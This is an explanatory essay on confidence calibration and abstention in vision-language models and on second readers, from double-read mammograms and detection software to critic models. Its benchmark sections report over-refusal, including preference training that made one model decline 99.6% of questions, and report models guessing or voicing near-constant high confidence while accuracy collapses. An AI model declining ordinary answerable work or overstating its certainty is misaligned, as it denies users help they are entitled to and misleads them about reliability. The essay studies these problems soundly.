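A small model's stated confidence can stay almost constant even when its accuracy falls. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on identifying the food in 100 photographs from four options, first with clean images and then with 18 kinds and degrees of damage. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90%. In the darkest photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but average stated confidence was still 87%.

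The model's constant stated confidence produced a low calibration error on clean photographs, where the model was nearly always right. The error jumped to 0.65 on the darkest photographs because accuracy collapsed while the stated confidence stayed the same.

Token probabilities were a better guide to correctness than stated confidence when images were moderately damaged. In four conditions where the model was 87 to 93% accurate, token probabilities scored 0.91 to 0.96 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while stated confidence scored 0.50 to 0.69. These scores are rough because each condition had only 7 to 13 wrong answers. On the darkest photographs, where the model was wrong most often, token probabilities scored 0.62, so they didn't reliably indicate errors there.

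*SIEVES* (2026) measures how many questions a model can answer while keeping the share of wrong answers within a set limit. It uses VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. One reasoning model answered about half of them correctly. With a 20% error limit, it could answer 7% of the questions when token probabilities were used to decide which to answer, and 27% when a separately trained selector was used. When the model's stated confidence was used, it could answer none, even with a 30% limit.

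Training can improve these figures. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then reason and rate its confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is closer to the lower one. For example, ratings of 0.3 and 0.9 combine to 0.45. The reward adds a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the overall confidence.

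Across 13 benchmarks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.421 to 0.098. Accuracy also rose from 52% to 73%, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model. The score for how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which is better evidence that the confidence estimates improved.

The visual rating has a weaker basis. Xiao and colleagues had no labels for whether a description was right, so they rewarded confidence in descriptions that met two conditions. The description had to change when most of the image was hidden, and the model had to give each word a clearly higher probability than the alternatives. A description can meet both conditions when the model has confidently misread the image.

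Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether the trained model's confidence depends on what it has written. When they replaced its description of the image with a different one, its confidence distribution stayed nearly the same in 82 to 90% of cases, up from about 40% for the original model. Hiding all of the description, reasoning and answer made both models more confident than hiding three quarters of that text. Confidence also did not systematically drop after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

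These results show that the confidence figure is a poor guide to the quality of the written reasoning, but it could still depend on the image, which stayed in the input throughout. A model that bases its confidence directly on the picture could reasonably disregard an inserted false description. Changing the picture tests this dependence more directly, and Qwen2-VL-2B clearly failed that test on the dark photographs.

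### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Of the ten popular language-model benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

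OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without images, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined most of the rest. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$, stating it in the question, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Abstaining scores zero. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

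$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ a mistake costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and at 0.9 it costs 9. With $t = 0$ there is no penalty and guessing always pays.

Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and a model knows the answers to 60. If it guesses the other 40, it gets about 10 of them right and scores 70 under ordinary scoring, while a model that declines to answer them scores 60. At $t = 0.5$, each wrong answer loses one point, so the guesser's 30 mistakes reduce its score to 40, while the model that declines still scores 60. The second version of Radiology's Last Exam uses the same penalty for confident answers.

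A stated threshold helps only if a model's confidence separates its stronger answers from its weaker ones. If Qwen2-VL-2B acted on its stated confidence of 87 to 90%, it would answer nearly everything at a threshold of 0.75 and almost nothing at 0.9, whatever the photograph showed. The penalty also doesn't depend on the source of the confidence, so a model still gets full credit for a safe guess based only on the question's wording.

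### MoHoBench and the problem with refusal rates

MoHoBench contains 12,158 questions about 2,334 images, and none of the questions can be answered from the image. Some need outside context or contain a false premise, while others are subjective or too vague. The main score is the refusal rate, the share of questions that a model declines. Across 28 models it averaged 21.3%, ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B.

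The average comes from unusually hard questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. They then included the same five models in the test. About a third of the questions are subjective, such as whether a scene evokes "the interconnectedness of all living beings". Most models declined fewer than 5% of these, but offering an opinion on such a question isn't dishonest if the model presents it as one.

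One form of preference training raised the share of the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 28.9% to 99.6%. The average helpfulness rating of its responses fell from 7.5 to 5.6 out of 10, and the average rating of its reasons for declining fell from 7.0 to 5.4.

A more basic objection to scoring models by their refusal rate on unanswerable questions is that a model can score 100% by refusing everything. In signal detection terms, an unanswerable question is the target and declining is the "yes" response, so this refusal rate is only the hit rate. It can rise because the criterion has loosened, meaning the model declines more readily whether or not a question is answerable. Suppose one model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 40% of answerable ones, while another declines 70% and 10%. The first has the higher refusal rate on unanswerable questions, but the second is better at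 telling the two kinds apart ($d'$ of 1.81, against 1.53 for the first).

MoHoBench mixed ordinary examples into its training data to prevent needless refusals, and this model's accuracy on the exam benchmark MMMU hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but most MMMU questions are multiple choice, which discourages declining to answer.

Several newer tests include answerable questions. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a benchmark that pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model answers the first and declines the second. A model that always answers or always declines therefore scores zero. For spatial questions with hidden objects, *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports both the share of refusals that were justified and the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. No model exceeded 55% on both.

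How testers create unanswerable questions can also affect what a test measures. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A probe given only the image identified the altered tables over 99% of the time. A model could therefore do well on such a test by learning to decline whenever a cell is blank, even if the question concerns a different cell.

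### When the picture is clear but the knowledge is missing

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, tested a model's knowledge to decide which questions it should decline. They selected clear pictures with questions that require outside facts, and asked the model each question ten times. They counted a fact as known if at least 70% of the answers were right. Of the 3,000 test questions, 60% were known and 40% unknown.

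They then trained LLaVA-1.5 to answer the known questions and say "I don't know" to the rest. Their truthful rate counts both correct answers and justified refusals. The table gives results, as percentages of all questions, for the 7-billion-parameter model without any instruction about declining.

| Training | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 |
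| Fine-tuning on target responses | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 |

ORPO and CPO are two other forms of preference training. The headline improvement, from 57.9 to 67.3, comes from CPO with a prompt that also explained when to decline and gave two examples.

Fine-tuning has the highest truthful rate in the table but loses a quarter of the correct answers. The untrained model rarely declined, so about 52 of every 100 answers were probably wrong, compared with at most 33 after fine-tuning. Giving up 11 correct answers to avoid at least 19 wrong ones is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.37. The penalty is surely higher than that for a medical question, but it may be zero for a quiz.

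Song and colleagues argue that the model learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge instead of memorizing a refusal. After ORPO, the average log-probability of "I don't know" rose by 0.17 on unknown questions, but it also rose by 0.12 on known ones. Much of the change is therefore a greater tendency to decline questions of either kind, and a smaller part is an improvement in telling them apart. Song and colleagues did not test any model newer than LLaVA-1.5.

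### Answering one part and declining another

Kim and colleagues wrote three questions for each of 3,100 images. The first contains only the problem, such as an illegible brand name. The second adds a part that the model can answer, and the third is fully answerable. The benchmark also covers unsafe requests and physical tasks that a model can't perform, but the table includes only the three categories that concern what an image shows. Each cell gives the success rate on the first question and then on the second.

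| Model | False premise | Unclear detail | Fact not visible | Fully answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% → 14% | 58% → 48% | 34% → 34% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 38% | 47% → 39% | 39% → 36% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88% → 40% | 80% → 50% | 52% → 48% | 89% |
| InternVL3-2B | 40% → 10% | 27% → 22% | 18% → 12% | 77% |
| InternVL3-2B, trained | 86% → 82% | 88% → 88% | 85% → 93% | 70% |

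GPT-5's 14% may not be as bad as it looks. A response fails if it correctly describes the man's glasses but ignores the misquoted T-shirt, even though few users would be misled. The low scores for facts that aren't visible are more worrying, because the model presents a guess as something the picture shows.

An instruction explaining when to correct, hedge or decline raised Gemini's score on unclear details from 47% to 75%, and on facts that aren't visible from 39% to 71%. Some of the failures therefore come from the model's default behavior rather than a lack of ability.

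After training on 1,300 examples, the small InternVL3 model outperformed GPT-5 in all three categories, but its success on fully answerable questions fell from 77% to 70%. When the training data contained only mixed questions, the model handled just 38% of the fully answerable ones. Adding answerable examples raised this to 60%, and a round of reinforcement learning raised it to 70%.

Some of the gain probably comes from practice with the question format, since the same procedure generated the training and test questions. But the trained model still beat the original on mixed questions built from four other benchmarks, scoring 56 to 62% compared with 16 to 25%. Even well-trained models can make bad corrections. For example, another small model trained this way correctly identified "SHIW" as wrong but changed it to "SHUW".

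### Training on requests with missing inputs

OpenAI applied a related method to GPT-5 during reinforcement learning. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled a tool or made it return an error. In others, it removed something the request depended on, such as the image a question was about.

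This approach avoids having to know what the model could have perceived, which is the hardest part of training for honesty. The trained model did much better than o3 on charts that OpenAI had removed, although GPT-5.2 later lost some of that gain. On AbstentionBench, a set of text questions that includes underspecified and unanswerable ones, GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3. That improvement is small, and this is another figure that doesn't show how often the model declined questions it should have answered.

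Missing images are an extreme case. A dark or blurred photograph may show enough to answer some questions but not others, so the model needs to learn how much evidence each question requires. Developers could train for this by damaging images to different degrees and using the $t/(1-t)$ penalty, while including enough clear images to keep the model from declining too often.

Google DeepMind's more recent Gemma 4 also learned from examples of hedging and refusal. Xiao and colleagues' reward goes further by favoring an accurate confidence figure even when the model answers. Combining this reward with deliberately damaged images would test whether the confidence figure can reflect the visual evidence.

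### How radiologists express doubt

Radiologists seldom decline to report a scan. They usually express their certainty in words, and some institutions define what the words mean. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York uses "consistent with" for a probability above 90%, "probable" for about 75%, "possible" for about 50%, "less likely" for about 25% and "unlikely" for less than 10%.

BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system for breast imaging, links the grade of a finding to a recommended action. A "probably benign" finding has at most a 2% chance of being cancer and normally leads to an early follow-up scan. Above 2%, the usual recommendation is a biopsy. If 2% is the point where the harms balance, a missed cancer counts as about 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The probability that justifies a biopsy can therefore be far below the probability needed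 to say that a woman has cancer, so a yes-or-no report can't serve both purposes.

Words that express uncertainty are unreliable without agreed definitions. When researchers have asked radiologists and referring doctors to assign probabilities to common phrases, the answers have varied widely, both within each group and between them. For example, a doctor may read "cannot exclude pneumonia" as a warning when the radiologist may have added it as a formality.

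Needless hedging can do harm even when every sentence is true. Suppose 5 of 100 chest X-rays show pneumonia, and a radiologist adds a hedge about pneumonia to 60 reports, including all 5. The other 55 patients may get another scan or unnecessary antibiotics, or their doctors may learn to ignore the hedge. If it appeared in all 100 reports, it would carry no more information than Qwen2-VL-2B's constant 87 to 90% confidence.

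Developers could give a model a similar scale and check it by counting how many of the findings it calls "probable" are real. About three quarters should be. Abstention tests don't usually check this. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of physics questions about videos, counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer, just as if the model had given the direction without doubt.

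## What a second reader adds

Some of a model's claims about an image will be wrong, however carefully it words its uncertainty. A second reader examines the same image to catch these errors, but it can catch only the ones it does not make itself.

### Two readers, independent or alike

Suppose two readers search street photographs for cyclists, each with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. A cyclist counts as reported if either reader reports one. If their errors are independent, the rates for the pair are

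$$H = 1 - (1 - 0.80)^2 = 0.96, \qquad F = 1 - (1 - 0.10)^2 = 0.19.$$

If the readers make exactly the same errors, the pair still has 0.80 and 0.10, and the second reading was wasted.

Even when the two readers' errors are independent, part of the gain comes from a looser criterion for saying yes. A single reader who said yes more readily, until the false-alarm rate reached 0.19, would have a hit rate of about 0.89, so only the last seven percentage points of the gain require a second reader.

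Other rules for combining the two opinions give different results:

| Rule, with independent errors | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Either reader is enough | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Both readers must agree | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Radiologists call the last rule arbitration. Under a similar rule, consensus, the readers discuss the image until they agree. Arbitration beats a single reader on both rates here, but the table's figures are based on a third reader who is as good on disputed images as on others. Disputed images are usually harder, so the real gain is smaller.

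### Double reading of mammograms

In European breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screening examinations in the Netherlands. Neither radiologist could see the other's opinion, and either could recall a woman for further tests. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

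These counts allow a rough estimate of how much the readers' errors overlapped. In total, 866 women had cancer, including those diagnosed later, so the first readers found 71% and missed 250. Second readers of equal skill with independent errors would have found 71% of those 250, but the actual second readers found 33%. They also added far fewer false alarms than the 2,260 or so expected if their errors were independent. Some of the overlap in misses was unavoidable, because a cancer diagnosed two years after a mammogram may not have been visible on it.

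Requiring two readers to reach consensus keeps referrals down. According to *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with consensus would have raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%, while increasing referrals only from 1.24% to 1.36% of women. The choice of second reader matters, since two breast specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. In one case, though, the first reader spotted a cancer that the readers then dismissed in discussion.

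*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* summarizes earlier studies in which double reading led to more recalls than single reading when there was no consensus or arbitration, and to fewer when there was. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, report that readers at one screening unit disagreed about 815 women in two years. The either-reader rule would have recalled all of them. Consensus meetings recalled 312, and 40 had cancer.

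### Computer-aided detection

Starting in 1998, radiologists in the United States could use software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram. It seemed like a cheap second reader, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance program for older people.

NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes a study, led by Joshua Fenton, of 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection software. With the software, 32% more women had to return for tests and 20% more had a biopsy, but there was no clear effect on early detection. NEJM Clinician reports that the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. The software made about 2,000 false marks for each real cancer it marked, so radiologists had to dismiss nearly all of its marks.

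Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied 625,625 newer, digital mammograms. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the detection software and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared about 91.5% of healthy women either way. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both ways found 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup, but they suggest a cause by citing an earlier experiment in which radiologists were more likely to pass over certain visible abnormalities when the software had not marked them.

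One randomized trial was more favorable to the software. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using the software with two readers, in 31,057 women. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that one reader with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.9% of women, while two readers found 7.06 and recalled 3.4%. The software therefore came close to replacing the second reader, but with more recalls. All the readers had at least six years' experience, which may partly explain why they did better with the software than radiologists in everyday US practice.

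### Automation bias

A reader who defers to software repeats its errors. This tendency to defer, called automation bias, makes the reader and the software less independent than they could be.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge). Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

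Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced readers. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) cites a mammography experiment in which they influenced radiologists at every level of experience, though the least experienced most. Training in how AI works doesn't seem to be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which erroneous model advice still misled physicians who had received such training.

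The problem isn't specific to machines. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians given inaccurate advice on chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether the label attributed the advice to an AI or to a colleague.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening missed and which were found before the next round or within two years.

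| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Hits rose and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, which a looser criterion alone can't explain. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

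Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The rates correspond to about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 versus 93), while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Most of the higher hit rate therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would have been found only later, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

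MASAI used AI for two jobs, so it also isn't a pure test of a second reader. The software sorted examinations by giving each a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more.

Radiologists could see the score from the start and had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist who opens a case with a score of 10 knows that cancer is more likely than usual, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that such sorting may shift radiologists' criterion without their noticing. The trial shows that the whole procedure works better than two radiologists alone, but not how much the sorting, the visible score and the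 marks each contributed.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results. Examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. When AI replaced one of the two radiologists, screening found 1.04 times as many cancers (margin of error 1.00 to 1.09), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

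### Asking the same model again

The easiest second reader to add to a vision-language model is the same model with a prompt such as "Check your answer against the image." In the common design, where the image comes before the question, the check starts from the same visual tokens. It might correct a utilization failure, because a new question can lead the model to use evidence it had ignored, but it can't recover a detail that the encoder lost.

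A model's errors can also survive when it checks its own caption, because the same language prior can produce both the caption and the check. In Li and colleagues' test, InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the objects the model said were absent when asked, so deleting those objects from the captions would have changed nothing. Running the model several times has the same weakness, because the runs aren't independent.

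A self-check is more useful if it changes the task, for example by reversing the question. Starting a new conversation also helps, because the model then answers without its first answer in context.

### A different model as critic

Shin tested a critic on 24 of the radiology scenarios that show the inattentional gap, in which a narrow request makes models leave out dangerous findings. In each scenario, GPT-4o mini wrote a report that covered the lung nodule but omitted the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received the original description and the report, with an open-ended instruction to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It restored the missing finding in all 24 cases.

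Shin ran the critic on 24 matched scenarios with no dangerous finding, because a critic that always raised an alarm would also score 24 out of 24. Shin's critic raised three false alerts, for a specificity of 0.88. It did not invent an acute finding in any of them. In one, it disagreed with the report's category for the nodule and its recommended follow-up, and in the other two it flagged missing statements that something was absent or unchanged.

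This is a good result, but the test had only 24 cases, so the true recovery rate could be as low as 86% and the true specificity as low as 68%. In routine use, if 10 of 1,000 reports omit something dangerous, a critic with a specificity of 88% would raise about 120 false alerts to recover those 10.

The test provides little evidence about vision, because the scenarios were text and the missing finding was written in the critic's input. It also doesn't show that the critic had to be a different model. GPT-4o mini reported nearly all of these findings itself when asked for everything significant, so the broader question may account for most of the effect. Running GPT-4o mini as its own critic would show whether a different model is needed.

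*Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes an older system that checks a radiologist's report against the chest X-ray and a recording of the radiologist's eye movements. The researchers deleted or negated 93 findings in the reports. The system recovered 71 of them and made nine false referrals.

Real misses would probably be harder to recover than these deleted findings. Awasthi and colleagues chose the deletions at random, so the simulated errors did not depend on how hard a finding was to see and were independent of the system's own errors by design. The radiologists had also noticed and reported these findings before the deletion, so their eye movements may have indicated where to look.

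A critic's main limit is that it can share the errors of the model it checks. On the hardest animal photographs in the test by Rayeed and colleagues, general resemblance misled nearly all the models, so a vote among them would confirm the mistake. Choosing a critic from a different developer therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different errors.

Developers can measure how much a critic adds by testing it on the cases the first model got wrong. Suppose each model finds 80% of targets overall, but the critic finds only 30% of those the first model missed. Together they find 86% of targets, whereas they would find 96% if their misses were independent. Developers should also test the critic on correct reports, because the language-model judge in HalluCXR flagged most of those too.

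### Object detectors and close-ups

An object detector is a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. It doesn't write sentences, so it has no earlier words to stay consistent with. Its errors may therefore differ more from a vision-language model's than another language model's errors would.

The simplest correction deletes from a caption every object the detector can't find, so an object stays only if both the model and the detector report it. Suppose a set of captions names 80 real objects and 14 invented ones, about what LLaVA-1.5 produced for every 100 real objects in its photographs. A detector with a hit rate of 0.80, a false-alarm rate of 0.10 and independent errors would leave 64 real objects and one or two invented ones. The captions become more truthful but less complete. HaloProbe's deletions also made captions less complete, though by much less.

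It is also doubtful that a detector's errors are independent of the vision-language model's. A detector trained on ordinary photographs can also learn that a chair usually stands beside a table, and small or half-hidden objects are hard for any system. Many detectors recognize only a fixed list of objects, so a program shouldn't treat an object missing from that list as absent from the picture. Marking an unconfirmed object as uncertain would preserve more information than deleting it.

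Another option is to crop part of the image, enlarge it and ask the model again. Unlike an ordinary self-check, this changes the visual evidence. Given a full image of 896 by 896 pixels, Gemma 3 represents an area of 224 by 224 pixels with 16 visual tokens. If a program enlarges that area to full size, the model represents it with 256. Enlarging adds no detail to the photograph, but each token has to hold less of the existing detail. A close-up can therefore correct some representation failures, such as the loss of a traffic light's color in compression.

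Cropping also removes context, which can help or harm. Without the rest of the kitchen, the model has less reason to expect a kettle, but a shape on the counter may become harder to identify. A program that crops only the places named in the first report can catch false alarms, but it won't find a cyclist whom the report left out. To catch omissions, it has to examine the whole image piece by piece.

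### People as reviewers

Human review is a strong check when the reviewer actually looks at the image, because a person has different experience from a model and can usually judge an everyday photograph at a glance. But automation bias may lead the reviewer to accept the model's report without looking, particularly when the report is fluent and most of its claims are right.

A reviewer can read an image correctly, record that reading, and still approve the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents graded breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes after seeing a wrong AI estimate of the risk. In 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, they still changed their recommendation to match the wrong estimate.

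Adding a person to a good model also doesn't guarantee that the pair will do as well as the better of the two alone. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of diagnosis from written cases, in which doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. The task didn't involve images and the model is old, but the result is a reason for developers to measure the reviewer and the model together.

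### Which reading comes first

The second reader should examine the image before seeing the first report. The best evidence comes from *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), which studied 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference.

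Agreement of this kind does harm because arbitration only examines disagreements. The effect on the number of cancers found was unclear, and the comparison is imperfect because screening centers differed in other ways. But Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch program without arbitration, which found 83% of cancers when second readers worked blind and 76% when they didn't.

De Vries and colleagues found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The study found no harm to patients, though it had no data on interval cancers. A confident, well-written model report might influence a reviewer in a similar way.

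For a vision-language model, a sound order would be:

1. The second reader, whether a person or a model, receives the image and an open question, but not the first report or any risk score.
2. It records its findings and how sure it is of each.
3. A program or a person compares the two reports and lists the differences, including anything that only one of them mentions.
4. A third reader, or a close-up of the disputed area, settles each difference.

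The wording of the question matters as much as the order. Asking the second reader "What is on the left?" avoids revealing the first reader's claim, as "Is there a cyclist on the left?" would.

This procedure requires at least one full extra reading. Shin's critic took less work because it read the case and the first report together, but all three of its false alerts were objections to what that report said or left out, not new findings. People who work with software could use the compromise in MASAI, where radiologists read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks, although they could see the risk score throughout.

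If the readers still disagree, the final report should include the disagreement. For example, "One reader found a small nodule in the left lung and a second did not" gives a doctor a reason to look again.
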